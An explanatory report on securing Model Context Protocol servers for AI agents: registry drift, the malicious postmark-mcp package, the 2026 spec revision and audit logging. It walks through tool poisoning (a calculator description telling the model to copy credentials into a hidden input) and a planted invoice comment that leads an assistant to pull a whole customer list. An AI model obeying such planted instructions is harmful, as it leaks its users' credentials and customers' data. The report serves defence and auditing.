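| Reads an open server's tool definitions | The tools' names, descriptions and inputs, and any obvious planted instructions | What the code does with the data |

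Sohail only sent probes, and did not call any tools or record anyone else's traffic. Anyone who recorded the encrypted traffic would see only addresses, times and volumes, as the wholesaler's network monitor does.

A scanner for planted instructions rated all seven open servers safe, but seven is far too few to draw conclusions about the rest. Sohail describes a trade-off in which the logins that protect most servers also stop outsiders from checking their tools. This is a bigger obstacle for researchers than for a company considering a server, because the company can get an account and read the tool definitions before any employee uses the tools.

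The study also found 65 of the 76 servers (85.5%) on Cloudflare's network. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each provider's share, is 0.736. Competition authorities treat anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated. A failure at Cloudflare could cut off many agents at once. But 56 of the 76 servers share one Smithery domain, so the measured concentration partly reflects how Sohail chose the sample.

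### Servers that change under the same name

A scan shows a server's state on only one day. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole official registry in August 2026 to see how its entries had changed. The registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. (A tracker counted about three times as many servers by mid-November.) Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one.

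The comparison covered the server's description, software packages and remote address, and any change in these is drift. Kraishan calls drift silent when the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes, for example when the owner rewrites the description or moves the remote address to another host.

Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed at least once and 40.6% changed silently. In 370 cases (4.2%), the remote address moved to a different host while the server kept its name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but a takeover would look the same in the registry, and MCP doesn't notify clients that have already installed the server.

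A "silent" change is often minor, since correcting a typo in a description counts as one. The rates exclude servers with only one version. The 370 servers are 1.7% of the whole registry.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports less alarming results for the same registry, based on 120 snapshots over 89 days from the end of April. Within 30 days, 11.9% of server entries had changed in any way, and only 3.3% had a changed description. Among servers with enough observations, three quarters never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

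Because the same servers change repeatedly, the daily rate makes drift easy to overestimate. The typical daily rate was 1.465%. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30, or 35.8%. The measured share is a third of that. For a company deciding how often to repeat a review, Bharti's figures are more useful than Kraishan's, which cover up to eleven months and only servers that publish updates.

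Both studies miss the text that matters most to an agent, which is the tool descriptions the model reads. The registry stores a summary of the server, at most 100 characters long, but not the tool descriptions, which come from the server itself. An owner could therefore rewrite every tool without changing the registry entry.

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers. Those with silent drift had almost three times the odds of a serious security finding. In a hand-checked sample of the scanner's findings, 44% were false alarms. Kraishan does not claim that drift causes flaws, and careless maintenance could well explain both.

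### postmark-mcp: one added line

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. In 2025, a developer published an npm package called `postmark-mcp`, which let AI assistants send mail through the service. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, which impersonated it. The first 15 versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. According to Koi, the security company that discovered this, nothing else in the package changed.

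If the wholesaler's assistant had used this package, a reminder to Harlow would have gone like this:

1. Dana asks the assistant to remind Harlow about an overdue invoice.
2. The model calls the email tool with Harlow's address and the text of the message.
3. The MCP server adds the outsider's address as a blind copy and passes the email to Postmark.
4. Postmark delivers it to both addresses, and the server reports success.

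The client usually has the fullest record of what an agent did, but here it would list only one recipient, because the server added the second address. The email logs would show both, and Koi advised users to search their logs for the outsider's domain. A company that routinely compared the recipients in both records could have caught the first stolen email. Restricting the MCP server to approved network addresses would not have helped, because the copy went out through Postmark itself.

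ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025 and puts the package's downloads at more than 1,643. OSV's public warning, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed nine days later, on 26 September. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, estimated that about 300 organisations were sending the outsider 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. To reach these numbers, which it calls a guess, Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use.

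The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact. This stopped new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept working and sending the emails.

### Tool poisoning and what clients show

Tool poisoning puts the attack in text that the model reads, whereas the `postmark-mcp` theft bypassed the model through an extra line in code that it never read. For example, the description of a harmless-looking calculator could include an instruction to read a file of credentials before every task and copy the contents into an input called `sidenote`. If the model follows the instruction, its next call sends the credentials to the attacker's server.

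Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tried four tool-poisoning attacks on seven clients. Five of the seven did not check tool descriptions for malicious content before passing them to the model. The team used the same model in all but one client and still got different results, and concluded that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Because the experiment hardly varied the model, it is better evidence that the client matters than that the client matters more than the model.

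Asking the user for approval did not reliably help. Claude Desktop and Cline showed every input to a call, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long ones. In one attack, the stolen credentials were just outside the visible part of the window. A user who approves dozens of calls a day is unlikely to scroll through each one.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits for agents. By default, 32 of them had no approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished applications.

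Overt tool poisoning seems to be rare in the official registry. Kraishan's scanner recovered 69,027 tool definitions from source code and found no poisoned ones. The scanner matches known kinds of wording, so it could miss a disguised instruction. Padilla reports findings under "tool poisoning" on 47 of 414 live servers, but that category also includes tool lists that change during a session, and Padilla treats the counts for each category as estimates. The attack is still as dangerous to a company whose employees install a server that someone has sent them.

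### What pinning, signing and renewed approval miss

If the wholesaler has reviewed a server, the simplest way to keep that review valid is to pin the version, which means installing one exact release and refusing updates until someone has checked them. Pinning would have kept the wholesaler on the last clean version of `postmark-mcp`, but it would not have protected a company that first installed the package after 17 September.

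Pinning works much less well for remote servers, because their operators can change the code at any time. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same tool calls to 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools' replies changed, although every recorded server version stayed the same. Some of these changes may be harmless, for example if the underlying data changed, but the version number doesn't show which ones are.

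Pinning a server to one version also keeps that version's flaws. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares two releases of MCP's reference server for Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. Both releases give the model the same definition of the relevant tool, but the older one misreads one input as a command option and creates a file, while the newer one rejects it. A company that compared only the definitions would not learn that it needed the update.

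A client can also store a hash of each tool definition, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text changes. This catches a poisoned edit if the hash covers the whole definition. Version 0.4.2 of the security scanner mcp-scan hashed only the description, so it gave no warning when a server added an input. Bharti recommends the same technique for registry descriptions, with regular checks of the full registry to catch new entries.

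A digital signature proves who published a program. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that it does not show what the program does with the data it receives. A signed release can still contain a hidden routine or a compromised dependency. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed version 1.0.16 like any other. Signatures do help against impersonation, because a company that accepted only Postmark's own signature would have rejected the impostor from the start.

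Sohail suggests a public log where server owners can add tool definitions but can't remove them. A company could compare the definition it receives with the logged one, even for a server behind a login. The log would supply the history that the registry lacks, but it would still cover only the definitions.

Asking for approval again after a change seems the natural answer, and its main drawback is the number of requests. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, measured that number on 604 releases of 39 public servers. One of their examples is Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. A new version added an input that lets the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets those commands. All the old calls still worked, so a compatibility check would have passed, but a safety rule written for one shell may not hold in another.

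The team found at least 76 such changes, in which a tool gained or widened an input that affects what an agent can do, where data goes or how a command runs. Most were in a few servers. The team also surveyed eight clients, developer kits and scanners. Of the six whose behaviour it could determine, none asked for approval again when a tool gained or widened an input.

Asking for approval after every change to a tool definition would have meant 2,004 requests over the releases in the study, 807 of them about wording alone. *SchemaCaps* proposes asking only when the new definition allows inputs that the old one did not, or when software can't decide, which cuts the number to 645. But the rule ignores descriptions, so a poisoned edit to one would pass without a request. A company that used the rule would need a separate check on the wording. Even with 645 requests, people may start to approve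 without reading, as Ameur and colleagues acknowledge.

Approval can also come too early, because a different version of the server may later carry out the call. If a call doesn't specify whether a new code repository should be private, version 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server makes it private, whereas version 1.3.0 makes it public. Kim and Kang showed that private code could become public if a model writes a call for the newer version and an older copy of the server carries it out. Their solution ties each call to the version the model saw, and allows another version only if it would have the same effect. In a test with six waiting calls, it completed the three harmless ones and blocked the three that would have made code public, while strict pinning, which allows no other version, blocked all six.

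Shen and colleagues list several ways a trusted server can turn hostile. The table shows how the remedies would handle these and a new input.

| Change | Pinning the version | Hashing the tool definitions | Asking again when a definition changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description gains hidden instructions | Stops it in a local package | Detects it | Asks, if the rule covers descriptions |
| A tool gains a new input | Stops it in a local package | Detects it, if the hash covers inputs | Asks |
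| The server's address moves to another host | Stops it only if the client also pins the address | Misses it if the tools look the same | Misses it if the tools look the same |
| A local package gets new code behind the same description | Stops it until the next update | Misses it | Misses it |
| A remote server gets new code behind the same description | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| A dependency becomes malicious | Stops it only if the company also pins dependencies | Misses it | Misses it |

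The most troubling row is new code on a remote server, because the company can neither see the code nor refuse the update. Ameur and colleagues staged a change in behaviour that left the definition identical, and none of the rules they tested caught it.

A description can also be wrong from the start. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare tools' descriptions with their code. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools and 35% of the servers. Most of the mismatches were probably not attacks. The most common kind was a tool described as doing more than its code could do.

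One tool that offered to convert a "local PDF file" uploaded the file to an outside service. Neither pinning nor a hash would catch this, because pinning would preserve the behaviour and a hash would only confirm that the misleading description had not changed. Reading the code would reveal the upload if the code is public. Otherwise, the best clue would be a network log showing an outgoing connection from a tool that supposedly works locally.

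## The July 2026 revision of MCP: what intermediaries can see

A company can't read the code of a remote MCP server or refuse its updates, but it can send its agents' calls to that server through a gateway and record them there. Before July 2026, a gateway could identify which tool a call was for only by searching the body of the message. MCP's maintainers released a revision on 28 July that put this information where ordinary web equipment can read it. The revision also removed sessions from the protocol, deprecated the Logging feature and tightened the rules on tokens.

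### The example request, field by field

A web request has headers, which are short labelled lines at the top, and a body that holds the content. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the specification that covers remote servers, gives the example of a client asking for the weather in Seattle.

| Field | Value in the example | Where it is | What a gateway can learn from it |
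|---|---|---|---|
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | `2026-07-28` | Header and body | Which version's rules apply |
| `Mcp-Method` | `tools/call` | Header and body | The client wants to use a tool, not just list the tools |
| `Mcp-Name` | `get_weather` | Header and body | Which tool |
| `arguments` | Seattle | Body only | What the client asked the tool for |
| `clientInfo` | `ExampleClient`, version 1.0.0 | Body only | What the client calls itself |
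| `clientCapabilities` | Empty | Body only | Which optional features the client supports |

If the server requires a login, the request also has a token in its `Authorization` header. The gateway still has to decrypt the traffic, but it can then apply rules to the headers without parsing the body. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, gives the example of a security team that wants to allow each customer ten database queries a minute, and none from test machines in one region. Enforcing such a rule used to require searching every message, so in most cases Körbächer has seen, nobody wrote it.

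If the wholesaler had had a gateway during the attack through the comment in Harlow's invoice, it would have logged calls to `find_invoices`, a tool that lists customers and a tool that sends email, all with Dana's token. That is much more than the network monitor recorded, and someone might find the sequence odd. But the log would not contain Dana's question, and it would contain the comment that changed what the model did only if the gateway also kept the replies.

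### What the headers leave out

The headers rarely identify the records that a tool reads. In another of the specification's examples, a client calls a database tool named `execute_sql`. The server's owner has marked the `region` input, so clients must copy its value into an extra header. A gateway can see the tool's name and the region, `us-west1`, from the headers. The query, which requests every row in a table of users, stays in the body. A query for a single user would produce the same headers. Reading the body would reveal the query, but only the reply or the database's log can show which rows came back.

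The one exception is "resources", the files and documents that MCP servers can offer directly. When a client reads one, `Mcp-Name` contains its address, so a gateway can log the exact file, such as `config.json` in a certain project. A company that relies on its gateway for records will learn more from a server that offers documents this way than from one with a general search tool.

The client's name is still unreliable, because any program can call itself `office-assistant`. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the `clientInfo` field is optional and meant for display, logging and debugging, and developers should not base security decisions on it. The revision makes the name easier to use in troubleshooting, because clients should now include it in every request instead of only when they connect.

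None of this applies to local servers, whose messages have no web headers and never pass through a gateway.

### Linking calls without a session

In earlier versions, a client and a remote server began with a handshake. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client sent with every later request. This tied the client to one running copy of the server, or required all the copies to share a store of sessions. Someone who stole a session ID could also impersonate its user. The July 2026 revision removes session IDs, which eliminates that risk. Each request now contains everything a server needs to process it, so any copy can answer.

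The session ID had a side benefit for investigators, since it grouped the calls from one connection. Its best replacement is a trace identifier, a long random number that every program involved in a task records alongside its own log entries. The revision fixes the field names for these identifiers, using a format that web developers already use. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a trace that runs from the AI application to whatever the MCP server calls. For Dana's question, it would work like this:

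1. The assistant creates a trace identifier and puts it in the body of each tool call, in a field called `traceparent`.
2. The gateway and the MCP server each record the identifier with the call.
3. The MCP server passes it on with its query to the invoice database.
4. An investigator searches for the identifier and finds all the entries together.

This could restore the link between Dana and a query by `agent-reader`, which otherwise depends on the MCP server's own records. But it can break at several points:

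- The client doesn't have to send an identifier at all. The specification only fixes the format for clients that do.
- The identifier is in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers misses it.
- The MCP server may not pass it on, or the database may not record it.
- Tracing systems exist mainly to find slow or failing requests, and many keep only a sample.
- The client chooses the value, so a malicious client can invent one or reuse someone else's.

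The application also controls when a new trace starts. If it starts one for every tool call, the read of Harlow's invoice and the email that followed will have different trace identifiers.

When a tool needs the user to confirm something, the server now ends the first request with a question, and the client retries the call with the answer under a new request ID. Körbächer (2026) points out in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that one operation then normally appears as two requests in the access log. An alert based on request volume would count the operation twice unless the company groups the entries by a shared identifier.

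### Why losing Logging costs little

The revision deprecated Logging, which is less of a loss for record-keeping than the name suggests, because the feature was a diagnostic channel. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a server used it to send the client messages, each with a severity level, and the client set how much detail it received. A typical message might report that a database connection was slow.

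An audit log has to record every access, and the person or program under investigation should not be able to switch it off. MCP's logging met neither condition, because the server's developer decided what to report and the messages went to the client, which might be the attacker's. According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), the new rules bar a server from sending log messages for a request that doesn't ask for them.

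Logging will keep working for at least a year. The suggested replacements are the operating system's error output for local servers and, for other servers, OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces and other monitoring data. They make it easier to store diagnostic data in one place, but a company still has to decide to have its servers record who read what.

### The authorization changes and the attacks behind them

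*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) describes how MCP's authorization rules developed. MCP launched in November 2024 without any. The March 2025 revision added a framework based on OAuth 2.1. The June 2025 revision required clients to name the server a token is for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for a different service. The November 2025 revision introduced client metadata documents, and the July 2026 revision made them the preferred way for clients to register.

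**Issuer validation** addresses the mix-up attack. An MCP client may use dozens of authorization servers, the services that sign users in and issue tokens. Suppose an attacker runs one of them, and Dana's client starts to sign in there. The attacker redirects her browser to the legitimate authorization server for her accounting system. She signs in, and that server returns a one-time code to the client. The client still treats the sign-in as one with the attacker's server, so it sends the code there, and the attacker exchanges it for a token to Dana's accounts.

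Under the new rules, the client records which authorization server it expects and checks that server's name, or issuer, against the one in the response before sending the code anywhere. In the example, the names differ and the client stops. But the rule has a gap, because authorization servers only "should" include their name. If a server leaves it out and hasn't announced that it includes it, the client proceeds under the Model Context Protocol rules. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a future revision.

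The revision **binds client credentials to their issuer**. A client often receives an ID and password when it registers with an authorization server. If an MCP server later switches to another authorization server, a client that doesn't track which server issued its credentials could send them to the new one, which might belong to an attacker. Clients must now store credentials by issuer, use them only with that issuer, and register again after a switch.

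**Client metadata documents** make it harder to impersonate a client. Under the older method, Dynamic Client Registration, any program could register under any name. Zhou and colleagues found many flaws in this feature. Under the newer method, the client's ID is a web address that the client's maker controls. The authorization server fetches a document from that address and checks the client's ID and return address against it. An attacker would need to control a company's website to pose as its web-based client.

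This gives investigators better evidence than `clientInfo`, because the authorization server can record which verified address received a token. The improvement is smaller for desktop programs, which receive the sign-in result on the user's own machine. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that the documents alone can't stop one local program from posing as another. It also warns that an attacker could give an authorization server an internal address to fetch, much as Padilla did with page-fetching tools.

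**Enterprise-Managed Authorization** is an optional extension that the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists alongside the core changes. It lets the company's identity provider, the service that handles employee logins, decide which employees and applications may connect to a given MCP server. It mainly addresses a blind spot, since a company may not know about connections that employees approve individually. With the extension, approvals go through a system that the company already logs, and the company can revoke them centrally.

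These rules would have done little to protect Mittwald's customers. Their tokens came from the right issuer and went to the right server, where an attacker read them. Authorization is still optional, so an MCP server with no login, like Chainstack's, can comply with the revised specification.

### Objections to the new design

Security companies and practitioners objected that the revision gives attackers new openings. Akamai, which sells web security services, published the most detailed critique shortly before the final release. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri accept that the revision removes older risks such as session theft, but argue that it leaves critical protections to developers.

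An attacker could send a request that names `find_invoices` in the header and `delete_invoices` in the body. A gateway that checks only the header would approve the request, and the server would run `delete_invoices`. To prevent this, the specification requires any server that processes the body to reject a request whose headers disagree with it, so the attack fails against a server that follows the specification.

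It could still work with an older version of the protocol, which has no such check. Gateways that apply rules to headers should therefore reject older versions, and Körbächer urges companies to add this to their settings immediately. A gateway could also miss a match if it doesn't decode names. Clients encode names that contain characters headers can't hold, and servers decode them before comparing. A malicious client could presumably get past such a gateway by encoding the name of a blocked tool unnecessarily.

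**Altered client-held state.** Because the protocol has no sessions, a server that pauses to ask a question can send its task state to the client, which returns it with the answer. Körbächer describes a server that asks whether to delete three files. A malicious client changes the state to skip the confirmation and target a system file instead. Akamai's team objects that the specification warns about such tampering but leaves each developer to protect against it.

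The final Model Context Protocol text says that servers must treat the notes that clients return as if an attacker had written them. If the notes affect permissions, access to data or business logic, the server must protect them against changes, for example with a cryptographic seal. The text leaves other decisions, such as how to manage the keys, to the developer. The official software kits handle some of this work. Model Context Protocol's *request_state* describes a component of the Python kit that seals the notes and verifies them on return. In the Ruby kit, the protection works only if the developer supplies a key, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*.

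A server can also keep the state itself and give the model a handle, such as a shopping basket ID, to include in later calls. Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that a handle is part of the conversation, so a planted instruction could make the agent reveal it. Pik (2026) makes the same point in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, written for Backslash, which sells security software for employees' computers.

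A stolen handle is dangerous if the server accepts it from anyone. If the server checks on every call that the handle belongs to the user whose token came with it, an outsider can't use it. The check does not stop an injected instruction from making Dana's own agent misuse her basket. The maintainers see visible handles as an advantage because the model can pass them between tools. Visible handles also help investigators because they appear in both the transcript and the request.

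**Secrets in headers.** Akamai's team also warns that a developer might mark an input that holds a password or personal data. Clients would then copy it into a header, which every gateway and logging system along the way could store. Model Context Protocol's *2243 http standardization*, the proposal behind the headers, advises developers not to mark such inputs and notes that encoding a value does not keep it secret. But this is only a recommendation, and the protocol has no way to recognise a password. It also isn't always obvious whether an input should be marked. If the wholesaler marks the `customer` input, its gateway can record that Dana's assistant looked up Harlow, but Harlow's name also appears in any other log that stores the headers.

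In SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026), Zavodchik says critical security boundaries are now "entirely dependent" on how developers implement them. "Entirely" is too strong, because many of the protections are compulsory. The maintainers have also decided to require a matching test before a new proposal becomes final, and they use the same tests to score the official kits. But a developer who writes a server without a kit can skip both the protections and the tests, and the companies that use the server may not notice.

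Pik's claim that gateways can't see any of the new risks is also too broad. It is correct for local servers, but a gateway can read the handle in the body of a call to a remote server.

### Which component has to provide each defence

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks on MCP systems by the component that can stop each one earliest, and names a second component to limit the damage if the first fails. Its six layers are the model, the host application, the client, the server, the network, and the registries and supply chain.

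The team makes the registry the main defence against a server that becomes malicious after a review, as `postmark-mcp` did, although a registry can only check what a developer has submitted so far. The host application is the fallback because it is present when the tool runs.

The same approach shows who has to act for the July changes to work.

| Component | Defence it has to provide | Strength of the rule |
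|---|---|---|
| MCP server | Reject requests whose headers and body disagree | Must |
| MCP server | Protect state that clients return | Must, if it affects permissions, data access or business logic |
| MCP server | Leave secrets out of marked inputs | Should |
| Client | Compare the issuer before sending a code | Must, if the response names one |
| Client | Use credentials only with their issuer | Must |
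| Gateway | Reject older versions when applying rules to headers | Should |
| Authorization server | Name itself in its responses | Should |
| Client, server and later services | Pass on trace identifiers | Optional |

The compulsory rules partly depend on the weaker ones. A client can't compare an issuer that the authorization server never sent, and a server's check on headers doesn't protect a gateway that lets older versions through. A different company may run the authorization server, which is easy to overlook because it has no layer of its own in MCP-DPT.

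Rostamzadeh and colleagues also compared 13 security products with the 49 attacks. They judged that 11 could address tool poisoning, but only one could address an attacker who intercepts traffic between client and server. They concluded that the products mainly protect tools and offer little protection at the host, network and supply-chain layers. They judged each product by what it is designed to do and did not test whether it works.

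The comparison also leaves out protection that the protocol requires. For example, only one product covered DNS rebinding, in which a malicious website uses a visitor's browser to reach a local MCP server. But the specification already requires servers to check which website a request came from, which stops the attack. A company with gaps at the network layer may therefore gain more from using servers that follow the specification than from adding another product.

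### How far older servers have been updated

The official SDKs for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the revision on the day of its release, and the Rust SDK supported it in a test version. Cloudflare's SDK for agents also supported it. Kale writes that Cloudflare customers such as Sentry and Linear adopted it right away, but Cloudflare says in the release post only that they could.

Nobody appears to have published a count of servers that have moved to the new version. Dhamsania warns that servers from MCP's first year probably rely on outdated assumptions, but gives no figure. The Agentic AI Foundation expected most servers that simply look things up to need only modest changes. Servers that depend on sessions, long-running work or control of a browser would need a broader migration, which may take some of them a long time.

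A kit's support for the new version also doesn't guarantee that a given call uses it, because clients can fall back to an older version when a server doesn't support the new one. According to migration notes from Model Context Protocol, even a client that falls back first sends a test request with the new fields. A company that counted those requests would therefore overestimate its progress, and would do better to count successful tool calls by protocol version. For calls that still use an older version, the gateway has to read the bodies, reject the calls, or let them through without knowing reliably which tool they use.

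## Google Cloud's audit logs for MCP: recording who read what

A gateway records only the calls that a company routes through it. The service that holds the data receives every request, including any that bypass the gateway, and can keep its own record.

Google Cloud, which rents out computing and storage, runs MCP servers for its own services and can write an audit entry for each call to them. One of these services is BigQuery, which companies use to store and analyse large tables. In this section's example, the wholesaler copies its invoices and customer list to BigQuery every night, and Dana's assistant queries them through Google's MCP server.

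### Which calls Google logs

Google's access-control system, IAM (Identity and Access Management), gives every permission one of four types. According to Google Cloud, the type of permission a call requires determines which log its entry goes into.

| Permission type | Typical operation | Log | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ADMIN_WRITE` | Changing who may open a table | Admin Activity | Yes |
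| `ADMIN_READ` | Looking up a table's settings | Data Access | No |
| `DATA_READ` | Querying the customer table | Data Access | No |
| `DATA_WRITE` | Changing rows in the table | Data Access | No |

By default, Google Cloud writes an MCP log entry when an agent changes who may open the customer table, but not when it reads the table or overwrites its rows. Somebody investigating a theft would find the missing entries more useful. They belong to the Data Access logs, which Google says are off by default because they can be quite large.

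An administrator can turn on the MCP audit logs by enabling the `DATA_READ` type for the service `mcp.googleapis.com`. That one type is enough for MCP, presumably because Google counts calling a tool as a read even if the tool changes something. The setting only affects future calls, so a company that enables it after a breach has no MCP entries for the breach.

The entries go to the Google Cloud project whose data the agent accessed (a project is a container for a company's resources and bills). The data's owner can therefore see reads by agents that other departments run. But the owner's project may also be billed for storing the entries, and a company with data in ten projects has to check that the setting covers all of them.

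Each audit log entry for an MCP call gives the service's name with `/mcp` added, such as `bigquery.googleapis.com/mcp`, so an administrator can filter for agents' calls. The filter finds only calls to Google's own MCP servers. If a contractor's forgotten MCP server queried BigQuery through the ordinary interface, its reads would appear without that label in BigQuery's own query log, where they would look like queries from any other program. That log is on by default, unlike most Google services' read logs.

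### One entry, and what it answers

An entry for a query on the customer table might look like this, in a simplified layout with invented values:

```
{"timestamp": "2026-11-12T09:14:07Z",
 "protoPayload": {
   "serviceName": "bigquery.googleapis.com/mcp",
   "tool": "execute_sql",
   "authenticationInfo": {
     "principalEmail": "agent-reader@wholesaler.example"},
   "requestMetadata": {"callerIp": "203.0.113.40"},
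   "status": "OK"}}
```

G-gen's *Google Cloud MCP Serversを解説*, a Japanese guide to these servers, confirms that the log entries include the server's endpoint and the tool's name. The `principalEmail` field, part of Google's general audit format, identifies the account that signed in.

| Question about the access | Does this entry answer it? |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | No, only that software using `agent-reader` did |
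| Which agent acted? | No, it could be any agent with that account |
| With which credential? | Yes |
| On which data? | Partly. It shows a query on BigQuery, but not which customers it returned |
| Where did the data go? | Partly. It shows the address that made the call, and nothing after that |
| When, and did it succeed? | Yes |

BigQuery's own log can fill in some of the fourth row, because it normally contains the text of the query and the names of the tables involved, though not the rows the query returned. An investigator can run the query again, but may get a different result if the table has changed since.

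The first two rows depend on how the wholesaler set up the account. hoop.dev's *Audit logging for MCP servers on BigQuery* reports that most teams reach BigQuery through a shared account like `agent-reader`, with dozens of automated jobs using the same key. hoop.dev sells a product for this problem, so it may overstate how common this is.

If Dana signed in to Google's server herself, the entry should contain her own address instead. The `/mcp` label would then distinguish her assistant's queries from the ones she runs by hand, but not between two assistants that both use her account. Agents that work overnight have nobody to sign them in, so each needs its own account. This gives an administrator more accounts to manage, but knowing which agent read the customer list is well worth the extra work.

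Even when a log correctly identifies who read the data, it doesn't establish that the read was appropriate. A read caused by a planted instruction would produce the same entry as the one above. MCPProxy's *Google Cloud Just Made MCP Default* (2026) points out that Google's access control decides whether an account may use BigQuery, not whether a particular agent should query a particular dataset for its current task. MCPProxy sells a proxy that would sit between the agent and Google's service.

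### The agent's machine, the gateway and the data service

A company can record an agent's access in three places, and none of them is sufficient alone.

| Where the record is | What it is best at | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's machine | The user's request, the text the model read and every call that followed | Anything the server did beyond the call, and entries that an attacker has altered or deleted |
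| A gateway | Calls from many agents to many services, in one format | Local servers, and agents that connect directly |
| The data service | Every read of its own data, including reads by forgotten tools | The person behind a shared account, and what happened to the data afterwards |

Two earlier cases showed the first weakness. OpenClaw keeps its records on the machine where the agent can run commands, and the client that sent mail through `postmark-mcp` had no record of the blind copy the server added.

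AuthZed's *Auditing and Logging MCP Server Activity for Compliance* argues against relying on gateways. If a developer's agent reads the production database through a local server, the gateway does not log the read. AuthZed adds that gateways often record a general service account instead of the person's name. Proper configuration can fix that.

A gateway is also an attractive target because it holds the credentials for everything behind it. Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a LiteLLM gateway, which routes requests to AI providers. The attacker's code ran as part of the gateway and collected API keys, the gateway's master key, database logins and passwords. An attacker with that much control could presumably also tamper with the gateway's log, which is another reason to send logs to a separate system.

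AuthZed, which sells authorization software, proposes using the permission check itself as the record. Before a tool runs, a central system checks whether this person may read this data, and stores the question, the person and the answer. This would produce a list of who had access to what, without storing any of the data. The approach is much weaker against injection. When the comment in Harlow's invoice sent the agent to the customer list, the check would have correctly recorded that Dana was entitled to the list, but wrongly recorded that Dana had asked for it.

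### Joining the three records

To find out why `agent-reader` read the customer list, an investigator has to match Google's entry with Dana's conversation, most obviously by time. Forty employees' assistants share the account and make 6,000 queries in an eight-hour day, an average of one every 4.8 seconds. If the machines' clocks can differ by five seconds in either direction, the ten-second window around Dana's call will contain about two queries from other employees' assistants. The investigator can narrow this down if both records contain the text of the query, but many companies remove that text to protect privacy.

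A trace identifier solves the problem if every program stores it. In this example, the calls pass through a gateway that replaces Dana's token with the shared account's credential, and the identifier begins with `7c1e`.

| Record | What its entry for `7c1e` contains |
|---|---|
| Agent's machine | Dana's question about overdue invoices, the invoice with the planted comment, and the model's call to `execute_sql` |
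| Gateway | Dana's token, the client name `office-assistant`, the tool, and the decision to allow the call |
| BigQuery | The `agent-reader` account, the gateway's address, and a query for every row in `customers` |

Together, the entries show that Dana asked about invoices, that a comment in an invoice contained a different request, and that the whole customer list left BigQuery as a result.

The identifier is most likely to get lost on the way to the last row. A database that logs the text of each query also logs any comments in it, so the identifier can go in a comment. The client or gateway should add it, because a model writing the query might leave it out or copy an old one.

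The identifier can be linked to Dana only through a record from a program that checked her token, which in this case is the gateway. AuthZed therefore overstates what the identifier does when it writes that trace context preserves the user's identity.

### What to keep, and for how long

Storing one short entry per call is cheap. At 2 kilobytes per entry, the wholesaler's 6,000 daily queries would add 12 megabytes a day to the log. Keeping full replies, averaging 200 kilobytes each, would add another 1.2 gigabytes a day. For a company this size, the storage costs would be trivial without the replies and bearable with them. AuthZed describes the storage costs of agents' activity as unsustainable, and a company with thousands of busy agents would have more reason to worry about them.

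The privacy risk is more serious. A log of full replies is a second copy of the customer list, often with looser access rules than the original. In November, an attacker broke into the systems of NEAR AI, which runs models and agents for customers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) lists the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents among the stolen data. Two other customers had API keys exposed in logs. DomainFactory's stolen logs also contained passwords.

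Full replies also contain text from outsiders, so an agent that reviews the log could follow an instruction planted in an invoice months earlier, much as in Tenet's attack through firewall logs.

Microsoft offers the most specific advice on this trade-off. Microsoft's *MCP08*, a guide for companies that run MCP systems on its cloud service Azure, recommends recording the following by default, in place of raw contents that may hold secrets:

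- a redacted summary of the call
- an identifier that links related entries
- the name of the tool
- the decision to allow or refuse the call

It also recommends storage that accepts new entries but no changes, and approval from two people before anyone deletes a log or shortens its retention period. Logs from the identity system, the tools and the data services should go to one place, with alerts for access outside working hours, repeated failed logins and sudden jumps in the amount of data read.

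This is good advice for most calls, but the guide is not entirely consistent. It also tells developers to record request parameters and set alerts for unusual values in them, which they can't do if the redacted summary omits those values. The recommended storage also makes mistakes hard to fix, because nobody can edit the log. In AuthZed's example, a support ticket containing a customer's credit card number ends up in such a log, and the company has to purge gigabytes of records that were designed to be hard to delete. Developers therefore have to redact each entry before it reaches permanent storage.

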